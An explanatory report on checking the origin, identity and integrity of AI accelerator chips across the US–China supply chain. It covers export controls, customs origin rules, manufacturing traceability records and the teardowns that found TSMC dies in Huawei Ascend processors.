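# Chip-Level Hardware Trust: Verifying the Origin and Integrity of AI Accelerators Between the United States and China

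## How an AI accelerator is made and what can be doubted about it

Chip-level hardware trust is the problem of checking a computer chip without relying on the claims of the companies that made and sold it. This report covers AI accelerators, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) sold by the American company Nvidia. The Chinese company Huawei sells a rival line called Ascend. Data centres use thousands of accelerators to train and run AI models, and the US and Chinese governments both regard them as strategic goods.

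Neither the United States nor China makes the most advanced accelerators entirely at home. Each unit passes through many companies in several countries, and its buyer has to rely on all of them. The buyer also cannot easily inspect the chip, because it contains billions of transistors under many layers of wiring, and the imaging methods that show them in detail usually destroy it.

### From design to data centre

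Vera Rubin is the Nvidia product to follow because it is now reaching customers in bulk. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. The name covers a family of chips, chiefly the Rubin GPU and the Vera central processor, and the racks in which they work together as one machine.

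The work begins in California, where Nvidia has its headquarters. The company is "fabless," meaning it designs chips but owns no chip factories, or fabs. It hires suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, from wafers to final testing. Nvidia's engineers write a description of what the circuit should do, and design software turns that description into a network of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one simple operation. The software then places the cells and routes the wires between them. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, sell much of this software.

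Chip designers also buy finished blocks of circuitry from other firms, because a tested block saves them from building everything anew, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the US standards agency NIST. A dishonest engineer, a supplier of blocks, or someone who had tampered with the design software could slip in a function at this stage, and it would appear in every chip of the line. Any of them could also copy the design, which is most readable at this stage.

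Design ends with a layout file, usually in GDSII format, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. Nvidia sends it to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Rubin's foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing with leap to chiplet design* reported that Nvidia had completed six chips and submitted several of the designs to TSMC for first production runs. The transfer itself is a weak point. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers an interceptor who changes the file on its way, an intruder in the foundry's file storage, and a single foundry employee with access to intermediate files. Any one of them could swap one standard cell for another, creating a hardware Trojan, a deliberate hidden change to the circuitry.

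The masks are made from the layout file, and each is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. In the fab, machines project these patterns onto a disc of silicon, the wafer, and etch and fill it layer by layer over months. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into dies, the single pieces of silicon that do the computing. Nvidia (2026) says in *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* that Vera Rubin uses TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. These numbers label generations of manufacturing and do not measure any part of the chip. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, though it also runs some in Arizona. TSMC's staff have the layout, the masks and the wafers in one place, so they could alter the circuit, copy it, or run extra wafers and sell the surplus. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists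 against a wholly malicious foundry that is free to change anything.

Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor dies and supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Moon (2026) reported industry estimates that give SK hynix 60 to 70% of the supply for Rubin and Samsung 25 to 30%. Both companies are South Korean. The American company Micron supplies the rest. Each stack sits on a base die, which is itself a logic chip. I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* noted that Samsung had moved its base die to a 4-nanometre process. Everything the GPU reads from or writes to the memory goes through the base die, so someone who altered it could corrupt or copy data without touching Nvidia's silicon.

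Packaging joins the processor dies and the memory into one component. Rubin uses a TSMC method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared layer of fine wiring and attaches the assembly to a substrate, a small board that connects it to the outside. Two packaging firms, SPIL of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, are adding capacity for Nvidia. The substrates come from Kinsus, in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and from Samsung Electro-Mechanics. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, most capacity for this kind of packaging is still in Asia, but Amkor's plant in Arizona could package TSMC's Arizona wafers without sending them back across the Pacific. A dishonest packager could substitute a die, add a component that isn't in the design drawings, or report good dies as scrap and sell them.

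Chips are tested both before and after packaging. Machines send signals into each chip, compare its responses with the expected ones, and reject chips that fail. A chip with a few faulty sections may still be sold as a slower model with those sections switched off. Much of this work is also done in Taiwan. Wang and Chen found in *Rubin testing supply chain takes shape* that packaging and testing firms there were expanding to serve Rubin. KYEC, a Taiwanese testing company, is among the partners that Nvidia lists. Rekhi and colleagues warn that if someone corrupts the testing stage, untested chips go into circulation with any faults or alterations the tests might have caught. Testers could also secretly release rejected chips.

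Around this time, a machine also writes a cryptographic key, or the material for making one, into a small protected region of the chip, a step called provisioning. This region, the root of trust, holds the chip's secret keys and checks everything that starts after it, beginning with the firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. The chip can later use its key to sign a statement about its identity and firmware for an outsider to check, a procedure called attestation. Anyone who copied the key during provisioning could make a different device pass as the original chip.

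The chip then goes into a server. Wistron, a Taiwanese manufacturer, runs a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, with a production line for the board that carries the Vera and Rubin chips, according to Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* (July 2026). Foxconn, Quanta and Pegatron of Taiwan, Dell and Supermicro of the United States and Lenovo of China are among the many firms that build complete systems. Nvidia (2026) says its Vera Rubin partners work in more than 350 factories across 30 countries, and that 150 of those partners are in Taiwan. An assembler handles power supplies, network cards and the small management processors that let operators control a server remotely. It could replace any of these, load altered firmware or send the whole machine to the wrong customer.

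Nvidia often doesn't deal directly with the final user. An accelerator may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and every sale is an opportunity for smuggling, as the researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. In its *Segment Information*, Nvidia could only estimate that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its fiscal year 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan.

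At the final site, the data centre operator physically holds the chip, chooses when to update its firmware, and can resell it or rent it out over the internet to people who never see it. When the chip reaches the end of its service life, dealers may reuse it in equipment sold as new.

Rekhi and colleagues pay particular attention to collusion because people at different stages of production have different knowledge and access. If a packager with unrecorded dies but no valid keys for them worked with a provisioning technician who had keys but no spare dies, they could produce units that look genuine on every list Nvidia keeps.

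### Four separate questions

Doubts about an accelerator fall under four headings, which call for different evidence.

- *Origin*: which factories made the dies and the memory, and who has held them since? The documented or measured answer is the chip's provenance.
- *Identity*: is this the very unit that its serial number or certificate describes, or another one in its place?
- *Integrity*: do its circuits and firmware do only what the specification says? An undisclosed way in, whether through circuitry, firmware or software, is a backdoor.
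- *Location and control*: where is the chip now, and who can command it? A function that lets someone other than the owner disable it remotely is a kill switch.

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys a rack of Rubin GPUs. A laboratory takes one apart and finds dies with all the characteristic features of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. This establishes the origin of the dies, but only for that unit, which the laboratory destroyed in the process. Another GPU from the rack then signs a fresh challenge with a key that Nvidia has on record. If nobody has copied the key, the signature establishes that GPU's identity.

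The signature does not establish the chip's integrity. If someone had altered the layout file before fabrication, every chip in that batch would carry both the alteration and a genuine key, and the signature would still be valid. The signature also doesn't show the company's regulator where the chip is, because the chip would sign in the same way after being trucked across a border. Timing how fast the GPU replies to a trusted server nearby could set an upper limit on its distance from that server, but would reveal nothing about its circuits or who was using it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that a chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or by a Chinese military contractor.

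### Export controls and who distrusts whom

Export controls are legal limits on what companies may send abroad and to whom. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces them for advanced chips, mainly in two ways. First, since 2022, sellers have needed a licence to ship chips above certain performance thresholds to China. Second, the Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled American technology without a licence, whatever country the goods come from. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. BIS also claims authority over certain chips that foreign fabs make with American tools or software, and TSMC uses both.

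The controls now affect even the route a chip takes. In February 2026 the American government allowed Nvidia to sell small amounts of an older accelerator, the H200, to particular Chinese customers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* explains that each unit must first enter the United States for inspection, which makes it subject to a 25% import tariff. Nvidia had not yet earned anything under the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in. The report says the company could not offer a competitive data-centre product that both governments would approve.

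The American and Chinese governments have different reasons for withholding approval. American officials worry most about location, because smugglers have repeatedly moved accelerators into China after they left Taiwan for a lawful buyer in a third country. They also worry about origin, because Chinese-made parts may enter American systems and because Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain dies from TSMC. Chinese officials complain about integrity and control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The Chinese government has also encouraged customers to buy from domestic suppliers, which serves its industrial policy as much as its security, so its warnings alone are not good evidence of a flaw in the chips.

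Both countries have depended on Taiwan. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to the same data in 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026).

Those percentages cover all foundry work, including simple chips on old processes. For advanced chips alone, CSIS puts TSMC's share at over 90% as of 2023. Newer figures allow a rough check. TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue from processes of 7 nanometres and below in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. If the mix was similar one quarter earlier, TSMC would have had about four-fifths of the advanced revenue it shared with Samsung's foundry and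 SMIC, even if those two earned all their money from advanced chips. Its real share among the three must be higher, because that last assumption greatly overstates its rivals' advanced revenue. The estimate leaves out chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. Nvidia could not move most of its orders to another foundry, and the Chinese designers barred by American rules from TSMC's advanced processes have had to turn mainly to SMIC.

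## Legal rules of origin and manufacturing records

The same accelerator can be Taiwanese for one legal purpose and American for another, because officials use different tests of origin. Customs officials assign a chip to one country to set a tariff. Export-control officials need to know whether American law still applies once the chip is abroad, and a government buyer may care only about which company made it.

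### Customs tests in the United States and China

American customs officials use the substantial transformation test. A product originates in a country if work done there turned its parts into a new article with a different name, character or use, a formula the Supreme Court used in 1908. The test has no numerical threshold, and officials apply it case by case. For chips, they have generally treated packaging as the decisive step, because a bare die is unusable until a packager connects and encloses it. If a Malaysian plant packages a die made in Arizona, the chip usually enters the United States as a Malaysian product.

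China's test starts from the tariff code, and a product originates in the last country where work moved it into a new four-digit heading. Most countries use the same headings. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers that for chips "the place of wafer fabrication (fab) determines the origin," as translated in Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China's Semiconductor Market*. A blank silicon wafer falls under heading 3818 and an integrated circuit under 8542, so fabrication changes the heading. Packaging does not, because 8542 covers bare dies as well as finished chips. The South China Morning Post described the fab as the place of "last substantial transformation," though the United States applies the same phrase to a different factory.

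The guidance mattered immediately to companies such as Texas Instruments and Intel, which fabricate chips in the United States. Their products would face China's retaliatory tariff even if they were packaged in another country, according to Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips*. Shares in SMIC rose 5.9% that day, and shares in Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, rose 14%.

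Importers still had to prove the fab's location with documents. Until then, they had often relied on product labels, according to a comment in TMTPost's *China Introduces New Rules on Chip Origin Certification* (2025). SMM's *Urgent Notice on Determining Origin of Semiconductor Products* (2025) reports that the association told them to have supporting documents ready for customs checks.

### Export law and the Applied Materials settlement

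BIS does not use substantial transformation. Its regulations cover everything located in the United States and every American-origin item, wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25%, and certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Anything outside these groups needs no American licence, so companies have a strong reason to want their products counted as foreign.

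Applied Materials, a Californian manufacturer of chipmaking machines, made this argument and lost. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company made ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, at a plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts. SMIC was a major customer for these machines. In September 2020 BIS told the company that it needed a licence to keep supplying SMIC, and in December it put SMIC on the Entity List.

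Applied Materials sought licences, but it also sped up a plan from that spring called "dual-build." Workers in Gloucester partly built each machine and shipped it to a South Korean subsidiary, along with the parts needed to finish it. The Korean plant completed and tested the machine, then sent it to SMIC. Some modules were stored in Korea, but nobody there worked on them.

The company's trade staff believed the Korean work made the machines foreign. They drew up a checklist for substantial transformation that relied heavily on hours of labour. When a shipment met it, they overrode the block their own software had placed on sales to SMIC. The company sent 54 machines this way between March 2021 and June 2022 and tried to send two more.

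In February 2026 BIS concluded that the machines had remained American. Production had begun in Gloucester and nearly all the remaining parts came from there, so the work in Korea had not created a foreign product. The hours of labour were irrelevant, and the export regulations do not contain the phrase "substantial transformation". Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300, which is twice the value of the equipment and the most the law allows. BIS (2026) called it the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed.

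Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) advised exporters that assembly in a third country will not by itself free a product from American export controls. But BIS limited its reasoning to work abroad that involves "little or no foreign-origin parts." The law firm ArentFox Schiff thought the case raised significant questions about how to treat other goods that foreign plants assemble with American components. The question has become less important for certain chipmaking tools going to SMIC. Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* notes that BIS has since removed the minimum-content threshold for these tools, so any controlled American content now brings them under its authority.

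### One accelerator under each rule

Suppose TSMC's Arizona fab makes the processor wafers for an accelerator and a Korean company supplies the HBM. A Taiwanese plant packages them together, and workers in Mexico build the result into a server.

| Rule | Packaged accelerator | Finished server |
|---|---|---|
| US customs | Taiwan | Mexico, if the assembly there is complex enough |
| China's 2025 guidance | United States, because of the Arizona fab | Guidance covers only chips; the change of heading points to Mexico |
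| US export law | American or foreign-made, depending on how BIS treats the packaging | Same uncertainty, but always under BIS authority while in the United States |

The origin under Chinese rules is less certain than it looks, because the package contains dies from two countries and the guidance is written for chips made in a single fab. Customs officers would probably assign the whole package the processor's country of origin, since the processor gives the component its main function.

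Export law is harder to apply because the wafers are American when they leave Arizona, but the Korean memory and the Taiwanese substrate have never been in the United States. In this, the case differs from that of the ion implanters. If BIS accepted that the packaged accelerator was foreign-made, the exporter would have to calculate its share of controlled American content. In a hypothetical $30,000 accelerator, Arizona dies worth $6,000 would make up 20%, below the usual threshold, while dies worth $9,000 would make up 30%, above it. The result would hardly matter for an advanced accelerator bound for China, because the rule on foreign goods made with American technology would cover it anyway.

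Where the percentage does matter, it depends on the exporter's own accounts. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) describes a $1 million settlement with the camera maker Teledyne FLIR. BIS alleged, among other failings, that the company had undervalued American content for years and so wrongly concluded that camera parts going from Sweden to China were outside American export controls.

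### Section 5949 and what suppliers must find out

No step in the example took place in China, but the law might still bar an American agency from buying the server. Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023 bans federal purchases of electronic products and services that include chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC, the flash-storage maker YMTC, and CXMT, which makes computer working memory (DRAM). The government can add other companies with ties to China or a few other countries.

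The ban depends on the company, regardless of where a product was assembled. A server board carries many small chips besides the accelerator, and a single flash chip from YMTC would rule out the board. So would a chip that SMIC made for another firm, even if only that firm's name appeared on the package.

The ban starts on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, a group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, proposed detailed regulations in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. No final rule had appeared by early December 2026.

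The FAR Council's proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), applies to even the smallest purchases. It also covers commercial IT services, so it could affect an agency that rents accelerators from a cloud company. The ban is broader for critical systems, such as those used in intelligence or military command. For example, an agency could not buy a drone's control station if the drone itself contained a banned chip. Agencies can keep their existing equipment and continue buying spare parts for it. Commercial products with no available alternative get an extra year, and agency heads can grant waivers of up to two years at a time.

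A company bidding for federal work would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its products and certify the result. It would start with its own information and what it could find from manufacturers and suppliers. If a chip's origin remained unclear, it would have to make its direct suppliers inquire and certify in turn. A company that found a banned chip would have to disclose what it knew about the maker, the chip's function and the facilities that designed, fabricated, packaged and tested it. After winning a contract, a company would have 72 hours to report any banned chip it discovered or had reason to suspect.

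A company would not have to hire an outside auditor for these inquiries, and it could rely on a supplier's certificate unless it had reason to doubt it. The FAR Council considered requiring a hardware bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, but dropped the idea after considering the likely cost and how widely the industry uses such lists. Its paperwork estimates come to 12 hours for each of 45,900 main contractors and about 4 hours for each of 229,500 suppliers. Nobody could trace every chip on a server board to its fab in four hours unless the manufacturers had already kept good records. In practice, the government would mostly collect statements that suppliers had made to one another.

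The FAR Council expects the consequences of breaking the rule to deter cheating. They may well deter a large contractor that depends on federal sales, but a foreign parts broker several steps down the supply chain has much less to lose.

A shortage of memory chips makes the problem more pressing. Lee (2026), in *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory*, writes that computer brands had booked shipments through the end of 2027, when the ban begins. Williams (2026), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, describes American companies weighing their immediate need for memory against longer-term considerations. CXMT is meanwhile suing the Pentagon over its designation as a Chinese military company, according to Wang (2026), in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*. Some members of Congress want to go further than Section 5949 and have asked the Commerce Department to ban all imports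 of Chinese memory and press allies to do the same, according to Shilov (2026), in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*. If CXMT's chips become common in ordinary computers, federal suppliers will have to check the origin of many more parts.

### Records from the wafer to the finished chip

The most detailed evidence of origin comes from the factories. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability* describes how they track a chip through production. A laser first marks each wafer with a code, typically of 18 characters. Before the wafer is cut, test machines write an electronic chip ID into a small write-once memory on each die. This ID gives the lot (batch of wafers), the wafer number, the die's position on the wafer and the test program.

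At the packaging plant, each substrate has its own code, a small square of dots. Cameras read it at each stage, and the plant records which process and machine the unit went through. The plant marks a barcode on the finished package and links it to the substrate's code. Because an accelerator contains several dies, the packager also needs to record which dies went into each unit.

If all these links survive, an engineer can trace a faulty accelerator to its lot, the machines that handled it and the test results of neighbouring dies. Manufacturers use the records mainly to find the causes of defects, and they are less convenient for a customs officer or a buyer. Reading the ID requires the right test program and an electrical connection to the chip. This kind of ID does not identify the country or even the factory, so someone then has to look up the lot in the foundry's database.

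Industry standards help companies exchange this information. SEMI, a trade association for chip manufacturing, publishes E142, a standard for maps of the dies on a wafer or substrate, and T23, a standard for tracking individual devices through the supply chain. IPC-1782, from an association of electronics manufacturers, sets levels of traceability for boards and finished products. A customer can name one of these levels in a contract to specify how much detail the manufacturer must keep.

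NIST's *Supply Chain Traceability: Manufacturing Meta-Framework*, first published as a draft in 2024, proposes a way to connect records across companies. Each company would record events such as making, shipping or receiving a part and link each record to earlier ones. A buyer with permission could follow the links from a server back to its accelerator and then to the wafer lot. The companies would not all have to use one database, but any supplier that did not take part would leave a gap in the records.

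### Where the chain of records breaks

Some gaps in manufacturing records have innocent causes. Dieter Rathei, who runs the chip-data company DR Yield, told Semiconductor Engineering that a factory may separate a wafer from its lot for extra processing or rework. The lot's history then no longer fully covers that wafer, so the factory needs a separate record for it.

Scrap is easier to abuse because a packager can write off a working die and secretly sell it. The die still carries a genuine ID, so a buyer would discover the fraud only by checking that ID against the packager's list of scrapped parts.

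Brokers, who buy surplus chips from one company and sell them to another, may have no documents from the original manufacturer. Tagging the chips later cannot recover the missing history. DUST Identity, for example, sells a coating of tiny diamond particles that settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy. Its chief executive suggested that manufacturers could use it to meet Section 5949's requirements for critical systems, and that a distributor could spray it onto an existing reel of parts. The coating could help show that nobody swapped the parts after spraying, but not where the distributor got them.

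Relabelling is even simpler. A counterfeiter grinds the markings off an old or rejected chip and prints new ones. The chip's electronic ID may not match the new label, but a buyer who cannot read the ID must rely on the label. Because the ID is ordinary data, another chip could also report the same one, which is one reason manufacturers also give chips secret cryptographic keys.

Factory records can all be accurate even when the customer is a front company. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo in 2024 after a die it had made for Sophgo matched one in a Huawei processor. The wafer, lot and test data could all have been correct, since the problem was who would end up with the chips. BIS later adopted a foundry due diligence rule to make manufacturers check such customers more carefully, and it tightened the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues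 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Digital signatures do not solve these problems. A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key approved a record and that nobody has changed it since. A packager could sign a statement that it received 1,000 dies, shipped 950 and destroyed 50, when it had secretly sold 30 of those 50. The signature would still be valid and the numbers would still add up. To catch the fraud, the foundry would have to watch the destruction or demand the broken dies back.

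The signature at least makes the signer responsible for the statement, which can help investigators later. In the Applied Materials case, BIS relied heavily on the company's internal documents to reconstruct what its staff had planned and shipped.

Comparing the records of different companies can expose cruder frauds, such as a packager shipping more accelerators than the foundry's deliveries would allow. The comparison fails if the two companies have agreed on false figures. It also requires someone who can see both companies' records, and chip companies guard these closely because the figures reveal what share of their dies work.

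## Identifying the factory from the silicon, and the TSMC dies in Huawei processors

When records are missing or false, the silicon still holds evidence of who made it. Every foundry builds transistors and wires in its own way, to dimensions that it sets long before production and rarely changes for one customer. A laboratory can measure those dimensions, but doing so destroys the chip.

### How a teardown works

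Commercial laboratories buy finished products, take them apart and sell the measurements, largely to chip companies, investors and patent lawyers. A technician usually X-rays the package first to see how many dies it contains and where they are, then frees them with acid, heat or careful grinding. In an accelerator, the processor dies normally lie face down on the wiring that connects them to the memory, so the technician has to detach them to see their circuits.

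Under a microscope, many dies show markings that the designer drew into a metal layer, such as a company name, a project code or a year. Memory makers mark their dies too. The markings are quick to read, but a designer who wants to hide its role can easily leave them out or draw another company's name.

The dimensions are much harder to fake. The technician cuts a thin slice through the die, photographs it in an electron microscope and measures the spacing of the transistor gates and the finest wires. Analysts also measure the SRAM, the fast memory built into every modern processor. It consists of millions of copies of one small cell, usually made of six transistors. The foundry normally supplies the design of that cell, so the same cell appears in chips from unrelated customers.

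The analysts then compare these figures with measurements from chips whose makers they already know. One figure is rarely enough to identify the maker. A memory cell takes up about 0.027 square micrometres in TSMC's first 7-nanometre process and about 0.026 in Samsung's, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The gates are about 57 nanometres apart in TSMC's process and 54 in Samsung's, and the wire spacing also differs. Several such differences together can distinguish the two processes.

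A match identifies a manufacturing process but not the specific fab, because a foundry may run the same process in several. It also doesn't identify the customer, which requires comparing the die's layout with the designs the foundry keeps on file. A company could also sell dies from two foundries under one product name, so one teardown does not establish the origin of other units.

Outsiders seldom see the full measurements. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian teardown company, announced that it had analysed Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator, but it released the findings to subscribers. Most public accounts of its work on Huawei therefore come from journalists, politicians and the companies involved.

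### The die in the Ascend 910B

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, when the American government extended its controls to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, so Huawei's later accelerators should have contained dies from SMIC. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made its main computing die. The attribution needed care because SMIC's 7-nanometre process closely resembles TSMC's.

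TSMC alerted the American government. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that the die matched a chip TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, and that TSMC suspended shipments to the company. Sophgo began in 2020 as a spin-off from Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin-mining machines, and the two companies share a co-founder, Micree Zhan. Unlike Huawei, Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time.

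According to TechSpot, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC as its own. TechSpot accepted that TSMC could not have known where the die was going, but argued that the order should have looked suspicious because a small company known mainly for its links to a mining business was asking for a large, expensive AI chip.

Sophgo denied any involvement, saying in a statement on its website that it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and that it complied with American export controls. It also said it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report. The matching die makes it hard to believe that Sophgo's chips never reached Huawei. But a physical match cannot show who got them there or what Sophgo's managers knew, and the public evidence on those questions comes from Reuters' sources. BIS evidently found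 the case persuasive, since it included Sophgo among the 16 companies it added to the Entity List in January 2025.

### The Ascend 910C

The 910C, Huawei's next accelerator, combines two processor dies in one package. TechInsights finished its initial analysis in August 2025 and again found TSMC dies, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*.

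The discovery raised the possibility that TSMC was still supplying Huawei through an intermediary. TSMC replied that Huawei had built the processor with the same die that TechInsights examined in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology." TSMC also said it had since stopped making and selling the chip. Teardown photographs can show whether two dies have the same layout, but not when they were made, because a die made in 2023 and one made in 2025 from the same masks would look alike. The electronic chip ID could identify the production lot and its date, but only through TSMC's own database.

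The Korean memory is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the TSMC dies. BIS introduced specific controls on HBM only in December 2024, and Chinese companies had stockpiled it in the months before. Selling it to Huawei would already have required a licence, but the memory may have passed through other buyers. Notebookcheck also reported that Huawei was obtaining HBM from products packaged loosely to make the memory removable. In that case, the stacks would be genuine, but the shipping papers would describe a different product.

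These findings also matter to Huawei's customers. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that in May 2025 BIS told companies it presumes the Ascend 910 series falls under General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods when they know an export violation has taken place. A data centre outside China that bought Ascend chips could therefore be breaking American law because of how Huawei obtained the dies.

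### How many dies Huawei obtained

A teardown cannot show how many other units contain the same die. The published estimates run from just over two million to nearly three million.

CSIS gives the lower figure, reporting that Huawei had "allegedly" obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Gregory Allen, a researcher there, had earlier attributed the number to government sources. The higher figure comes from the researcher Lennart Heim, who told Reuters that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Some of the gap could be dies that failed testing or never reached Huawei, since Heim's figure is for chips made and CSIS's is for chips Huawei received.

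The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated the value of the wafers rather than the number of dies. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), cited its figure of roughly $500 million in a letter to BIS. Suppose that a 7-nanometre wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 80 dies, which is about right for a die of the 910B's size. Then $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers with room for four million dies. Huawei would have received two million working dies if half of them worked, and three million if three-quarters did. The spending estimate is therefore compatible with both of the other counts.

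Some reports also confuse dies with accelerators. Notebookcheck wrote that Huawei had obtained enough dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, but each 910C needs two dies. Three million dies would make at most 1.5 million 910Cs, and two million would make one million, before any losses in packaging. Huawei may not be able to use all the dies soon, because HBM is scarcer than the dies. Notebookcheck expected Huawei to produce 653,000 910Cs at its pace in October 2025, which would take about 1.3 million dies.

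### Whether TSMC paid a penalty

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The legal maximum is twice the value of the transactions, which would be about $1 billion if SemiAnalysis's figure of $500 million is right.

Several websites have since reported this possible penalty as fact. Notebookcheck, for example, incorrectly wrote in October 2025 that TSMC "got fined $1 billion." BIS ranked Applied Materials' $252.5 million settlement of February 2026 as its second-largest penalty ever. Seagate's $300 million settlement of 2023, for selling disk drives to Huawei, was larger, so a $1 billion fine on TSMC would have put Applied Materials third. Moolenaar still described TSMC's penalty as "potential" in August 2026, and BIS does not appear to have announced one since.

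TSMC may never pay the maximum. Seagate had sold about $1.1 billion worth of drives, so its penalty came to 27% of their value.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The Sophgo case exposed a weakness in the export controls. Foundries often had only the customer's word that a chip was below the performance thresholds.

In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this failed. Chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could order a die just below the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product. A foundry that sold bare dies would not see the HBM. Some contracts prohibited the foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and even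 with the file it was hard to work out how fast the chip would be.

BIS therefore based its foundry due diligence rule on two things manufacturers can check themselves: the process generation and the number of transistors. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance due from 31 January, and covers foundries and the outside companies that package and test chips. As first published, it worked as follows.

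1. The foundry checks which process it used. If it made a logic chip on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre accelerator. It then needs a licence to export the chip to any country.
2. The foundry checks who designed the chip. The presumption falls away if BIS has put the designer on its approved list. It also falls away for an "authorised" designer, which has a temporary status open to companies based in Taiwan or certain allied countries and without a Chinese parent.
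3. For any other designer, the foundry looks at who will package the chip. The presumption can still fall away if the foundry itself does so outside China, or if a packaging company on another approved list does. Whoever does the packaging must confirm that the finished component has fewer than 30 billion transistors. From 2027 the limit is somewhat higher for components without HBM.
4. If none of this applies, the foundry must get a licence or refuse to ship.

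The transistor limit applies to the whole package, so splitting a large processor into smaller dies does not avoid it. A foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into each square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die counts as 27 billion transistors, which is within the limit, but a package with two of these dies counts as 54 billion and exceeds it. Sophgo's die, at about 665 square millimetres, would have exceeded the limit by itself.

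ArentFox Schiff notes that authorised designers are subject to extra due diligence and quarterly reporting in return for their temporary status. They originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, after which those that had applied could remain authorised for 180 days from their application. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026 and predicted that this would produce 20 more approved designers.

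The rule makes it much harder to lie about a chip's performance, but approval still depends on knowing who the designer is. A front company in an allied country whose owners hid their connection to China could pass the second step if nobody investigated the company.

### The dispute over whether the rule applied

The foundry rule's legal status became uncertain because it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The outgoing Biden administration had issued both rules in the same week of January 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

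Moolenaar wrote in the August 2026 letter to BIS that if nobody was enforcing the worldwide requirement, a foundry might conclude that it could send bare advanced dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the required checks. He knew of no foundry that had done so, and wrote that TSMC and others had followed the rule since it took effect. He asked BIS either to issue guidance confirming the requirement or to formally withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and put the foundry requirement in a separate regulation.

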